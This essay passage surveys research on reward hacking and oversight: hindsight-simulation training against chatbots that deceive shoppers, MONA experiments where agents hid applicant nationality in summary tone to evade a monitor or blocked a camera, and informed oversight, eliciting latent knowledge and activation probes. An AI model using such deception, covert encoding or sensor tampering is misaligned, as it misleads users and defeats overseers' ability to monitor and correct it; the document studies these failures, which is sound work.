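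Liang and colleagues base a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), on this idea. They argue that the value of advice often depends entirely on what people do with it. If so, a rating given at the end of a conversation is a forecast of how the advice will turn out, made by a person the AI has been influencing throughout the conversation.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

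In their model, a user talks to the AI until time $k$ and then acts on their own for $N$ more steps. The user's utility is the discounted sum of rewards from the acting phase alone,

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is the user's action and $r$ reflects the user's own preferences. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, and let $EU(s, z)$ be the utility to expect if the world is in state $s$ and the user acts from state of mind $z$. The *foresight value* and the *hindsight value* are

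$$V_{\text{fore}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hind}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big].$$

Here $b$ is the user's belief about the world and $P^W$ is the belief of a *world model*, an AI model that predicts what will happen. In both formulas the conversation affects what the user does, as it should, since that is how advice helps. In the foresight formula it also affects how likely the user thinks each state of the world is. The AI can therefore raise its score by making the user optimistic, even if every outcome stays the same or gets worse. The resulting behaviour, inventing or exaggerating good features and omitting bad ones, is called *positive illusion*.

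Suppose that a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and that none of the ones on sale has it. Buying the right television would be worth 1, buying the wrong one −1, and leaving the shop 0. An honest chatbot sends the customer away, for a value of 0 on either formula. A chatbot that lies and leaves the customer 95% sure gets a foresight value of $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$ and a hindsight value of −1. Training on foresight favours the lie by 0.9, and training on hindsight favours honesty by 1. (The gap of 1.9 is an overestimation error about the future.)

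### Simulating the outcome

Liang and colleagues simulate consequences because waiting for real ones is slow and deliberately exposing people to bad ones is hard to justify. A language model plays a customer who consults the chatbots of two competing shops and decides what to buy. The simulated customer then learns from the world model how the purchase turned out and says which shop gave better service. The customer learns only about the item they chose under *partial hindsight*, and gets the full set of information under *oracle hindsight*.

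Each shop has three items with eight features apiece, which the chatbot can see and the customer can't. Buying an item that lacks the required feature has a true utility of −1, and buying nothing has a utility of 0. The utility of a suitable purchase is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task, with the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-70B as both customer and world model. They used the comparisons to train smaller chatbots with PPO, which trains against a reward model, and DPO, which learns from the comparisons directly. The table gives results for the chatbot Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

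| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | partial hindsight, chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The first chatbot's customers were almost completely satisfied, but they would have been better off not shopping. The same pattern appeared with another model, Llama-3-8B, in restaurant recommendations and course advice.

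How far ahead does the evaluator need to look? Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the effect of stopping after $N$ steps. It assumes the same Boltzmann-rational evaluator as Lang and colleagues' model. If $\Delta R$ is the true difference in return, the probability that the evaluator prefers the first outcome lies within

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\Delta R \pm \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}\right)\right),$$

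where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ measures the evaluator's reliability, and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. The authors treat ordinary RLHF as the case $N = 0$. If rewards vary by at most 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, the margin of error is 9 at $N = 0$, about 1.1 at $N = 20$ and 0.05 at $N = 50$. So a longer horizon brings the evaluator as close as we like to someone who sees the whole future.

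The speed depends heavily on the discount factor, though. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the margin is still about 60 at 50 steps and takes about 760 steps to fall to 0.05. The theorem also covers only one source of error, the part of the future beyond the horizon. It assumes that the outcomes shown to the evaluator are accurate and include everything the evaluator cares about.

### The human study

To test whether real people would react like the simulated ones, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform. They assigned 20 people to each of 10 shopping scenarios. Ten people in each scenario talked to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback (RLHF), and the other ten talked to one trained with partial hindsight (RLHS). Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO.

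Participants had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features they couldn't see. They could ask about the feature or the price, and they received answers the model had generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The regret rate is the share of returns.

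| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' first ratings hardly differed, so a company that looked only at them would have no reason to prefer either one. After learning the outcome, people lowered their ratings of the RLHF chatbot by an average of 1.09 points ($p = 4 \times 10^{-9}$) but did not lower their average rating of the RLHS chatbot. First ratings also correlated with true utility for RLHS but showed no significant correlation for RLHF. The effects are large, but the p-values probably overstate the certainty because the study's 200 shoppers shared only ten sets of pre-written answers per chatbot.

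An advantage of measuring regret by returns is that a return is a choice about a particular purchase and doesn't depend on what someone thinks a "3" means. But the purchases were imaginary, so returning one cost nothing. Only buyers could return anything, so a customer whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a good television would have counted as having a utility of 0 and no regret. The chatbot also influenced who became a buyer, so the two groups of buyers may have differed even though the researchers had assigned participants to chatbots at random. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 is closer to a withdrawal of reward than the regret rate is, because it reflects a second judgment by the same people on the same scale.

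A bigger problem for the hindsight view is that the "outcome" in this study was a fact about the product that was already true during the conversation and available to the chatbot. A fully informed evaluator would have known it too, and could have marked the chatbot down immediately. So the study is good evidence that uninformed ratings reward deception, but it doesn't show whether hindsight adds anything to full disclosure. Testing that would require consequences that nobody could find in the product table, such as whether the customer still uses the 3D mode a year later.

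### Luck

Suppose a chatbot truthfully recommends a reliable television and the customer gets one of the few that arrive broken. The customer may well want to withdraw their high rating, but they have learned nothing about the advice, so the withdrawal fails the third condition of the regret criterion. An unfounded claim is harder to catch when it turns out to be true. For example, some products in the RLHS experiments had an unspecified resolution, and a chatbot that claims 8K for one of them will keep its reward whenever it happens to be right.

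If evaluators gave numerical scores and training averaged them, luck would mostly cancel out, and the hindsight value is itself an average over possible states of the world. Comparisons, however, can favor the worse advice. Suppose one piece of advice gains the user 1 in 95% of cases and loses them 100 in the rest, while another always yields 0. The first is worth −4.05 on average, but an evaluator who sees one outcome of each will prefer it 95% of the time, and a reward model trained on those comparisons will rank it higher. A longer horizon doesn't fix this. The problem had little chance to arise in the marketplace experiments, because the outcome depended mostly on which item the customer picked.

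Simulation offers a remedy, because a simulator can run the same advice a hundred times and show the evaluator the range of outcomes. It would then make sense to count a reward as legitimate if the evaluator would still give it after seeing the outcomes that the behaviour made likely, regardless of which one actually occurred.

Another option is to use the outcome as evidence about the action without scoring the outcome directly. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) does this with a "teacher" that reconsiders each recorded action, given the original task and the action's observed consequence. Training moves the agent, which doesn't see the consequence, towards the teacher's choices. The agent can therefore learn from actions that failed. Luck can still affect training, because a teacher that knows how a gamble ended may favour whatever would have won.

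### Harms nobody sees and simulations that are wrong

Liang and colleagues include a failure of their own method. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, but A costs \$950 and B costs \$770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only A qualified. The customer bought it and would have found on delivery that the racks adjusted. The advice wasted \$180, and the customer had no way to find out because partial hindsight never revealed option B. The paper's formula gives the purchase a true utility of about 0.81, compared with 1 for option B. Regret about a choice depends on knowing the alternative, and people usually get only partial hindsight. Oracle hindsight would reveal the mistake, but outside a simulated shop somebody would have to work out what the alternatives would have led to.

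The simulator can also be wrong, but the authors argue that its errors are independent of what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. To ensure this independence, they keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. They also tested a weak simulator by using Llama-2-7B as its own. True utility after PPO training was then 0.12, slightly below the 0.18 with the larger model but far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

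The reply works against persuasion, since a chatbot can't flatter a simulator that never receives its messages, but not against errors that stay the same from one episode to the next. If the world model predicts that every herbal supplement cures insomnia, the chatbot will learn to recommend supplements and can earn the reward without distorting anything. The simulator is then another proxy with an exploitable fault. In a separate check with human participants, the simulated customer's preferences matched the majority's in all ten scenarios, and its actions matched 95% of the time. That is reassuring about the simulated customer, but it doesn't test whether the predicted outcomes are right.

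### The case for judging beforehand

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *MONA*. They define reward hacking as scoring well by means that the agent's designer would reject after coming to understand them, which is a form of the regret criterion. But they expect future systems to find strategies that nobody understands even after seeing the results. Training that rewards results will reinforce those strategies whenever the results look good.

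Their worry is about *multi-step* reward hacking, in which at least two steps are needed for the undeserved reward and neither is enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it chooses each action to maximize

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big],$$

so a first step that earns nothing can still pay off through what it makes possible later. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) removes the sum and maximizes only

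$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the evaluator's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The evaluator may think as far ahead as they like, consult experts and take weeks to decide, but they must not use the action's actual consequences. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as each step looks sensible to the evaluator in advance.

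The MONA paper proves that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward. The agent still has an incentive to control its current approval, for example by making a bad action look promising. The paper states that MONA can't solve sycophancy or other single-step hacks. The proof doesn't rule out all multi-step hacks either, because the first step of one might win approval by accident.

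They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- *Writing tests, then code.* A Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes a program that has to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests and programs that did little more than pass them. The MONA model earned less reward and did better on hidden, high-quality tests.
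- *Loan decisions.* The model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the right answer every time and cash flow does so 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to smuggle nationality into the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never objected. The MONA model scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.
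- *A camera in a grid world.* The agent should push one box into a hole, at which point a camera ends the episode. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two. The MONA agent pushed in one.

The coding result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, conceded that training would have applied no pressure against trivial tests if the first step had rewarded correctness alone. He thinks the language model grading the tests also mildly favored thorough ones. MONA stopped the later reward from outweighing that preference but didn't create it.

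The experiment most relevant to hindsight is a variation on the loan task in which Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forward-looking approval with an outcome. A frozen copy of the decision-maker read each summary and made the loan decision, and the summary received the same reward as that decision. The hacking came back even though the optimization was still myopic. The agent learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, and the frozen model responded to it.

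Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tests MONA with imperfect approval. The baseline is the original project's released results for a neural network in the grid world, where ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with ideal approval led to no hacking and to the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with classifiers trained on examples. The best version also showed no hacking, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. These were small runs, mostly with a single random seed and a few thousand training steps at most, compared with about a million in the original. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is little evidence of safety.

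### What the two approaches disagree about

Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as a remedy for sycophancy, a single-step problem, and cite the loan variation as a concrete example of how hindsight feedback can fail. For future superhuman systems, they think it is safer to keep feedback forward-looking and address single-step hacking in other ways, such as giving evaluators better help.

RLHS and MONA differ on which part of the process an AI is more likely to corrupt. RLHS treats the evaluator's expectations as the weak point and uses outcomes to correct them, while MONA treats the measured outcome as the weak point and uses the evaluator's expectations to limit the damage. Each can be right about its own examples. A chatbot may persuade a buyer that a television has 8K resolution, but it can't change the resolution the buyer finds after opening the box. In the loan task, the measured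 outcome rewards discrimination, so looking at more outcomes makes the problem worse.

Approval can also depend on outcomes to a greater or lesser degree. Farquhar and colleagues set out a scale, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The evaluator predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action.
2. The evaluator predicts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on.
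3. The evaluator hands the prediction to something more powerful, such as a prediction market.
4. The evaluator finishes the task in a simulator, and the result determines the approval.
5. The AI finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The AI finishes the task in reality, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

RLHS is closest to the fourth level, with a simulated customer in place of the evaluator. The paper warns that at this level an agent can nudge whoever finishes the task into completing the hack for it. The warning seems fair, since a chatbot that gives advice is meant to nudge people towards decisions. The problem with prediction markets is subtler, because traders in the loan task might spot the coded nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and bid up the approval without anyone mentioning why.

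Filan concludes from cases like this that the dangerous evaluator is one who knows that a plan's result will look good but not how it came about. An evaluator who doesn't foresee the good result won't reward the plan, and neither will one who sees both the result and the trick behind it. Lindner agreed, though he thought that such dangerous evaluators would be uncommon outside cases like the prediction market. For the regret criterion, this means that extra information can make the second judgment worse than the first. Someone who sees only that the loans were sound would raise the reward for the discriminating model, but would withdraw it on learning that the same application fails when the applicant is English. A hindsight evaluator therefore needs to know how the outcome was produced as well as what it was.

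That answers the loan example as a matter of defining reward hacking. But MONA is mainly about how to train a system, and a training method has to work with evaluators who may not understand the path even when they see all of it. Relying on approval in advance has a drawback, which MONA illustrates with move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and requiring approval in advance would probably have discouraged it. Filan doubts that this is the best example, since commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, but accepts that other computer moves make sense to people only after ten more have been played.

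Farquhar and colleagues accept the loss for systems that might be dangerous, and don't recommend MONA for current ones. But it would be odd to call AlphaGo's reward for move 37 illegitimate just because nobody would have approved the move beforehand. The rules of Go determine who won, and an evaluator who had watched the rest of the game would have let the reward stand.

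## An evaluator who knows what the agent knows

An evaluator can watch an agent write every word of a plagiarized essay and still think the essay is original. Waiting for the consequences may not help, because readers can enjoy the essay for years without coming across the book it copies. The evaluator doesn't know, as the agent does, that some passages match that book. Under informed oversight, the third version of the regret criterion, a reward is illegitimate if the evaluator would withdraw it after learning everything the agent knew that bears on the quality of the work.

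In two 2016 posts, *Adequate oversight* and *The informed oversight problem*, Paul Christiano explained why an evaluator needs to know what the agent knows. He also explained when it is enough for the evaluator to be smarter than the agent, and why it usually isn't.

### When a smarter evaluator is enough

*Adequate oversight* begins with a case in which the hope is justified. Suppose that the agent and the evaluator are ideal Bayesian reasoners, who assign a probability to every claim and instantly draw every conclusion that their evidence supports. They start from the same beliefs, and the evaluator has all of the agent's evidence plus some more. Let $U(a)$ be the true value of an action $a$, and let $I_A$ and $I_B$ be the evidence held by the agent and the evaluator. The evaluator pays a reward equal to its own estimate of the action's value, $B(a) = \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid I_B]$. Because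 $I_B$ includes everything in $I_A$, a standard rule of probability gives

$$\mathbb{E}[B(a) \mid I_A] = \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid I_A].$$

If the evaluator knows what the agent knows, the reward the agent expects for an action equals what the agent thinks the action is worth, so an agent that wants reward will choose the action it thinks is best. For example, an agent might think that an essay is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8, while the evaluator can tell which. The agent expects a reward of 6, so it will submit the essay if the alternative is worth 5 but not if the alternative is worth 7. The evaluator would want the same choices from anyone with the agent's evidence.

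The evaluator can still make mistakes, as long as the agent can't foresee them. *Informed oversight* expresses this by requiring the reward to be an "efficient estimate" of the true value relative to the agent. We can write the foreseeable part of the evaluator's mistake as

$$\delta(a) = \mathbb{E}[B(a) \mid I_A] - \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid I_A],$$

which is the overestimation error that the agent itself would predict. An agent that wants reward maximizes the value it expects plus $\delta(a)$. In the ideal case $\delta(a)$ is zero for every action and makes no difference.

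Real reasoners have to work out what follows from the information they have. Someone who owns every book in a library, for example, hasn't necessarily compared each one with the essay they are reading. According to Christiano, the argument fails once the agent searches for arguments about particular actions, because it can then know something about its chosen action that never occurred to the evaluator. The evaluator would have to be better informed about that action, even if it may know more about nearly everything else, and an agent that wants reward will tend to choose an action for which $\delta(a)$ is large.

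*Informed oversight* gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. The agent finds one and hands over a fragment of the grid. The evaluator is better at Sudoku and can solve the puzzle, but most of its solutions don't match the agent's fragment, so it can't tell whether the fragment belongs to a solution.

### A copied essay and a hidden string

*The informed oversight problem* calls the agent A and the evaluator B. A receives an input $x$ and produces an output, B scores the output, and training searches for a version of A that gets high scores. The aim is for the trained A to maximize the true value $U$ "to the best of A's ability". B is smarter than A and also wants $U$ to be high, so we can't blame a failure on a stupid or malicious evaluator.

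In Christiano's plagiarism example, B wants original work, but A has drawn on more sources than B can search. Suppose A's honest essay would score 6. A copied essay looks like a 9 to B but is worth only 2. B has the skill to judge the essay and lacks only the title of the book A copied. If B were given that book, B would recognize the copying immediately and withdraw 7 points.

Christiano also built a toy model in which we can count how much work B would have to do. Both agents can consult an *oracle*, a function $O$ that turns any string of bits into another string that nobody can predict without consulting it. In a slightly simplified version, A and B receive an input $x$ of $n$ bits, and A must output a longer string $y$. Nearly every $y$ has a true value of 1. The value is 0 only if $y$ equals $O(zxx)$ for some string $z$ of $n$ bits, where $zxx$ means $z$ followed by two copies of $x$.

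Suppose A picks a $z$ at random, makes one query to the oracle and outputs $O(zxx)$. B can check the output by trying values of $z$ to see whether any gives $y$. If $n = 100$, there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ values to try, so even with a trillion queries, B's chance of finding the right one is less than one in $10^{18}$. The output therefore passes B's check and earns almost full reward, although its true value is 0. B fails despite making a trillion times as many queries as A because it has to recover from the result a $z$ that A simply chose.

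A record of A's queries would solve the problem. B would find $zxx$ in the record, repeat the query, get $y$, and lower the score from 1 to 0. This counts as a withdrawal under the regret criterion because B's values and the output haven't changed, and B has learned only how A produced the output.

In this simplified version, A gains nothing by cheating, since an honest random string scores just as well. But B's scoring doesn't discourage cheating either, so any other advantage can make cheating worthwhile. In the essay example, copying earns A three extra points.

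If B refused to reward whatever it can't verify, it would have to refuse the honest strings too, because nobody can prove in a few lines that a string isn't $O(zxx)$ for some $z$. *Informed oversight* mentions the possibility of making A generate its string by a provably random procedure, but doubts that this would work for problems that aren't much like this one. A comment on the article contrasts this case with the Sudoku example, where the solver can prove that its fragment is good by revealing the rest of the grid, and will be willing to do so. With the hidden string, the only short proof is a proof that the output is *bad*, and A has no reason to offer it. Realistic work will have many arguments on both sides, so B needs a way to get the unfavourable ones.

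A neural network doesn't keep a list of queries either. If it memorized a book during training, it can reproduce a chapter without looking anything up, and a complete log of its actions would not show the source.

### Paying for disclosure

An obvious approach is to pay A for information. B could score the output together with an explanation and add a bonus for how informative the explanation is. If $\lambda$ is the weight on information, A receives

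$$B(\text{output}, \text{explanation}) + \lambda \cdot \text{information}.$$

Christiano argues that this fails whether $\lambda$ is small or large. A omits bad news if $\lambda$ is small and picks actions that have a lot to disclose if it is large. The essay example shows both failures. Suppose that naming the copied book counts as one unit of information and that the honest essay has nothing to disclose.

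| A's choice | Reward |
|---|---|
| Write an honest essay | 6 |
| Copy and conceal the source | 9 |
| Copy and disclose the source | 2 + λ |

No value of $\lambda$ makes the honest essay A's best choice. A copies and keeps quiet when $\lambda$ is below 7, and copies and admits it when $\lambda$ is above 7.

The result is less bleak if A can also disclose something about honest work. If A could earn credit for half a unit of information by explaining how it wrote the honest essay, it would get $6 + \lambda/2$ for honesty, which would be its best option whenever $\lambda$ was between 6 and 8. But B would need to know roughly where that range was, and this depends on how bad the concealed facts are, which B doesn't know. The range also disappears if the misconduct is much more interesting to read about than the honest work.

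Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes fines instead of bonuses. B makes a check that has only a small chance $p$ of exposing forbidden behaviour, and imposes a fine proportional to $1/p$ when it does. If ordinary rewards are at most 1 and the fine is exactly $1/p$, an agent that knowingly does something forbidden can expect at most

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 - p \cdot \frac{1}{p} = -p,$$

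which is less than zero. If the library has a million books and B opens one at random, the fine for a match is a million. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that punishment must grow as it becomes less certain.

The fines that Li and colleagues impose on deceptive agents rely on a monitor that can find the evidence in a complete record, whereas Saunders's fines are meant for evidence that B can hardly ever find. In the oracle model with $n = 100$, the fine for a random guess at $z$ would have to be about $10^{30}$, and B would almost certainly never impose it. An agent that learns by trial and error would then never find out that the fine exists. Saunders therefore assumes that the agent correctly understands how the rewards work, which is a strong assumption when training is supposed to teach the agent what earns reward.

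The fines also distort the choices of an agent that isn't sure whether its work is forbidden. Saunders imagines an agent that can write about either Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. So many books discuss Shakespeare that the agent might accidentally repeat one, so it writes about the blog post even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable. Depending on how B sets the fines, the agent would also prefer work whose faults would be easier or harder to detect. With a fixed fine, it prefers work whose faults B would be unlikely to find. Saunders proposes setting each action's fine according to its actual chance of detection, but he admits that this chance is hard to estimate.

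In Saunders's second proposal, from *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, B scores the action *before* reading the explanation, then rewards A for whatever the explanation adds to what B already knew. The first time A copies a book, it gets a 9 for the essay and a bonus for explaining the trick. B then knows what to look for, so the next copied essay gets a 2 and no bonus, and honest work becomes the better choice. Each essay is a separate episode, so A gains nothing by saving the trick for later.

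The scheme requires explanations that teach B about a whole class of tricks, not just one essay. There may also be a period when A can carry out a trick but can't yet explain it, so A isn't honest about the trick and B can't detect it. Each explanation earns its bonus only once, so A has very little to learn from in training.

Under the proposal, an evaluator can also have good reason to leave a reward in place even though it is illegitimate under the regret criterion. B gives the copied essay 9 points, regrets it a moment later, and deliberately doesn't take them back. A company does much the same when it pays an outsider for reporting a security flaw. The 9 points are illegitimate as a reward for the essay because an informed B would not have given them, but taking them back would teach A to keep quiet.

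### What counts as knowing

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* turns informed oversight into a general principle. It says overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and could "always correctly endorse" that output. For example, if a system proposes a plan with harmful side effects, the overseer can ask it to describe them. The system will either answer honestly or decide to hide them, and that decision would be part of what it knows.

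The second half of the principle is demanding because someone can have all the relevant facts and still weigh them badly, which is why the paper's goal for oversight adds unlimited reflection. The first half uses "know" unusually broadly. The paper defines it through *intrinsic reasons*, which are factors that the system could in principle predict and that must therefore be present in the system or its training process. The system needn't be able to put them into words. It counts as knowing a factor if researchers could train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to detect that factor. The paper compares such factors to a person's unconscious biases.

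*Extrinsic* reasons lie in the outside world. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, the harm depends on a fact that nobody told the chatbot. The paper calls this a mistake, not misalignment, and excludes it from what informed oversight is supposed to catch. It also excludes the case of an AI that designs a new chemical compound without realizing that the compound has destructive properties. An evaluator who knew everything the AI knew would also have approved the compound.

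This exclusion makes informed oversight easier to achieve than oversight by an evaluator who knows everything, but it also means that informed oversight can't guarantee a good outcome. For accidental harms, the paper relies on other measures, such as staged deployment, systems that check an action's safety before allowing it, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. Even for the harms it covers, the paper treats the principle as feasible in theory but leaves open whether anyone can put it into practice.

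### Rewards for unknowing errors

Saunders raises a possible problem for his fines, in which A writes an essay that happens to resemble a book it has never encountered. B gives the essay a 9, later finds the book, and would now like to lower the score, because the essay adds little to what was already in print. But learning everything A knew wouldn't have changed B's score, since A didn't know about the book. An evaluator who sees everything relevant and one who knows only what the agent knew can therefore reach different verdicts on the same reward. It seems right to say that the score was too high but that A didn't hack anything, because B's failure to check the library played no part in producing the resemblance.

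A different kind of error occurs when a system has the information it needs but doesn't use it properly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions an AI that missed the sarcasm in advice to put glue on pizza so that the cheese would stick, and passed the advice on. A summarizer that misreads a table makes a similar error. The reward should be lowered in these cases, but the paper classes such errors as mistakes, and it would be strange to call one a hack if it could as easily have lost the model points.

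But training can also produce ignorance that earns reward. The paper describes a stock-trading AI that earned reward for making money and lost it when the developers caught it trading on inside information. Training might then select an AI that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent step, and that would sincerely deny cheating if asked. The simulated claw that hovered in front of a ball did not even know there was an observer to fool. Both systems exploited a fault in the way people gave reward, and it would be perverse to excuse them because training had kept them ignorant. The paper's definition of an intrinsic reason covers such cases because it includes the training process.

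So the agent's knowledge doesn't determine whether a reward was hacked. An agent that works out a trick and uses it is hacking the reward, even on its first attempt. An agent that doesn't know about the trick can also be hacking the reward, if it behaves that way *because* the faulty reward made the behaviour more common. An error that the evaluator merely failed to notice doesn't count as hacking.

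Developers can test this distinction. Suppose that before training, a model misreads tables in a way that makes a drug look better in 5% of its summaries and worse in another 5%, and that hurried raters like good news. If after training the model makes flattering errors in 12% of summaries and unflattering ones in 1%, the ratings have probably taught it to misread in the direction that raters reward, whether or not it is aware of any particular error. If both rates fall together, the remaining errors are probably ordinary ones. No single summary would reveal the difference, which is another reason to apply the criterion to policies and not to individual episodes.

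"Hacking" can reasonably be taken to imply intent, in which case the word shouldn't apply to a claw. But a developer who limits it to deliberate exploitation will need another name for the same fault in the reward, and will have an incentive not to look too closely at what the system knows.

### An evaluator worth trusting over the agent

Informed oversight requires getting the agent's knowledge to the evaluator. Christiano's later idea of *ascription universality* describes what success would look like. An agent may hide something when asked what it believes, so the definition considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to a computation. For example, if a chess program's moves make sense only if it believes White is losing, we can ascribe that belief to it even though its output never states it.

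An evaluator is universal with respect to a computation if we would trust the evaluator's beliefs over any beliefs that we could reasonably ascribe to the computation. In simplified form, for any quantity $X$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \mathbb{E}_B[X] = b,\ \mathbb{E}_A[X] = a\big] = b.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the agent's estimate, $\mathbb{E}_B$ is the evaluator's, and the outer $\mathbb{E}$ is our own. If we learned that the agent estimates $a$ and the evaluator estimates $b$, we would adopt $b$ and ignore $a$.

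The argument that failed for ordinary reasoners works for an evaluator who knows what the agent knows. This evaluator rewards each action according to what it believes the action is worth. If the agent prefers action 1 to action 2 because action 1 earns a higher reward, then the evaluator believes action 1 is better. Since we trust the evaluator over the agent, we must agree, and nothing the agent knows could give us a reason to withdraw the reward.

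No fixed evaluator can be universal for every possible computation, since there are always more complicated ones. The definition therefore allows the evaluator more resources as the computation grows, and a practical version could also inspect the computation and the data that trained it. Candidates for a universal evaluator include a person helped by debating AIs, but nobody has shown that any candidate qualifies. The definition is also unfinished, because Christiano never specifies exactly which ascriptions of knowledge are reasonable. An ascription can't supply the knowledge itself, as it would if we credited a program that answers "yes" to every question with knowing Fermat's Last Theorem.

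The definition also depends on who is judging the evaluator. It requires that *we* trust the evaluator, not that the evaluator is right, so an evaluator that persuaded us with bad arguments could pass. Someone who knows things the evaluator doesn't won't consider it universal.

### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines the problem for a system whose knowledge is hard to extract from its neural network. Its example is an AI that operates a vault containing a diamond. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes a plan of action and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI searches for plans whose footage they would like. Some of these plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some way, because otherwise it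 couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards.

The developers could add more cameras, which might work for a while. But Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on this, since a system that searches for good-looking footage may find plans that fool all the cameras. They consider instead adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter on simple situations, where they are sure of the answers, and hope that it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

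At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* works out what the predictor believes and puts it into human terms. This may take some work, because the predictor might represent the contents of every point in space, whereas a person thinks of a diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the footage. They give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. If the people labeling the training data ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it repeats the mistake.

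The regret criterion would be useless if the reporter were a human simulator, which answers questions with what the evaluator already believes. Suppose the evaluator approves a plan based on the footage, then asks the reporter whether anything is wrong and judges the plan again. The answer adds nothing to what the evaluator believed, so the second judgment matches the first however bad the plan is, and every reward appears legitimate.

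Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training method is certain to produce an honest agent if it depends only on the agent's behaviour, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. An agent that says what people would judge to be true can behave just like an honest one in every case that training covers. The theorem doesn't show that honest agents are unlikely, since training might favour them for other reasons. It also doesn't apply to methods that use information from inside the agent.

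### Reading a model's knowledge

Researchers have since built several tools for getting hidden knowledge out of language models. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use specific knowledge while denying having it. Models in one family wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The techniques that worked best in all three settings didn't need access to the model's internals. The researchers wrote the beginning of a reply and let the model finish it, and the completion often revealed the secret.

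Other methods do use the internals. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to answer ordinary questions about another model's *activations*, the numbers that pass through its network as it processes text. (These oracles are unrelated to the random function in Christiano's toy model.) The tests included naming a secret word that the other model hinted at but never stated, and discovering that further training had made a model misaligned. Such an oracle could give an evaluator the equivalent of the list of queries that B needed, but only if its answers are accurate. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes earlier work in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), fine-tuning an oracle can also give it blind spots for particular concepts. An evaluator who relies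 on such an oracle may be worse off than one with no oracle, because the oracle's failure to mention a concept looks like evidence that the concept was absent.

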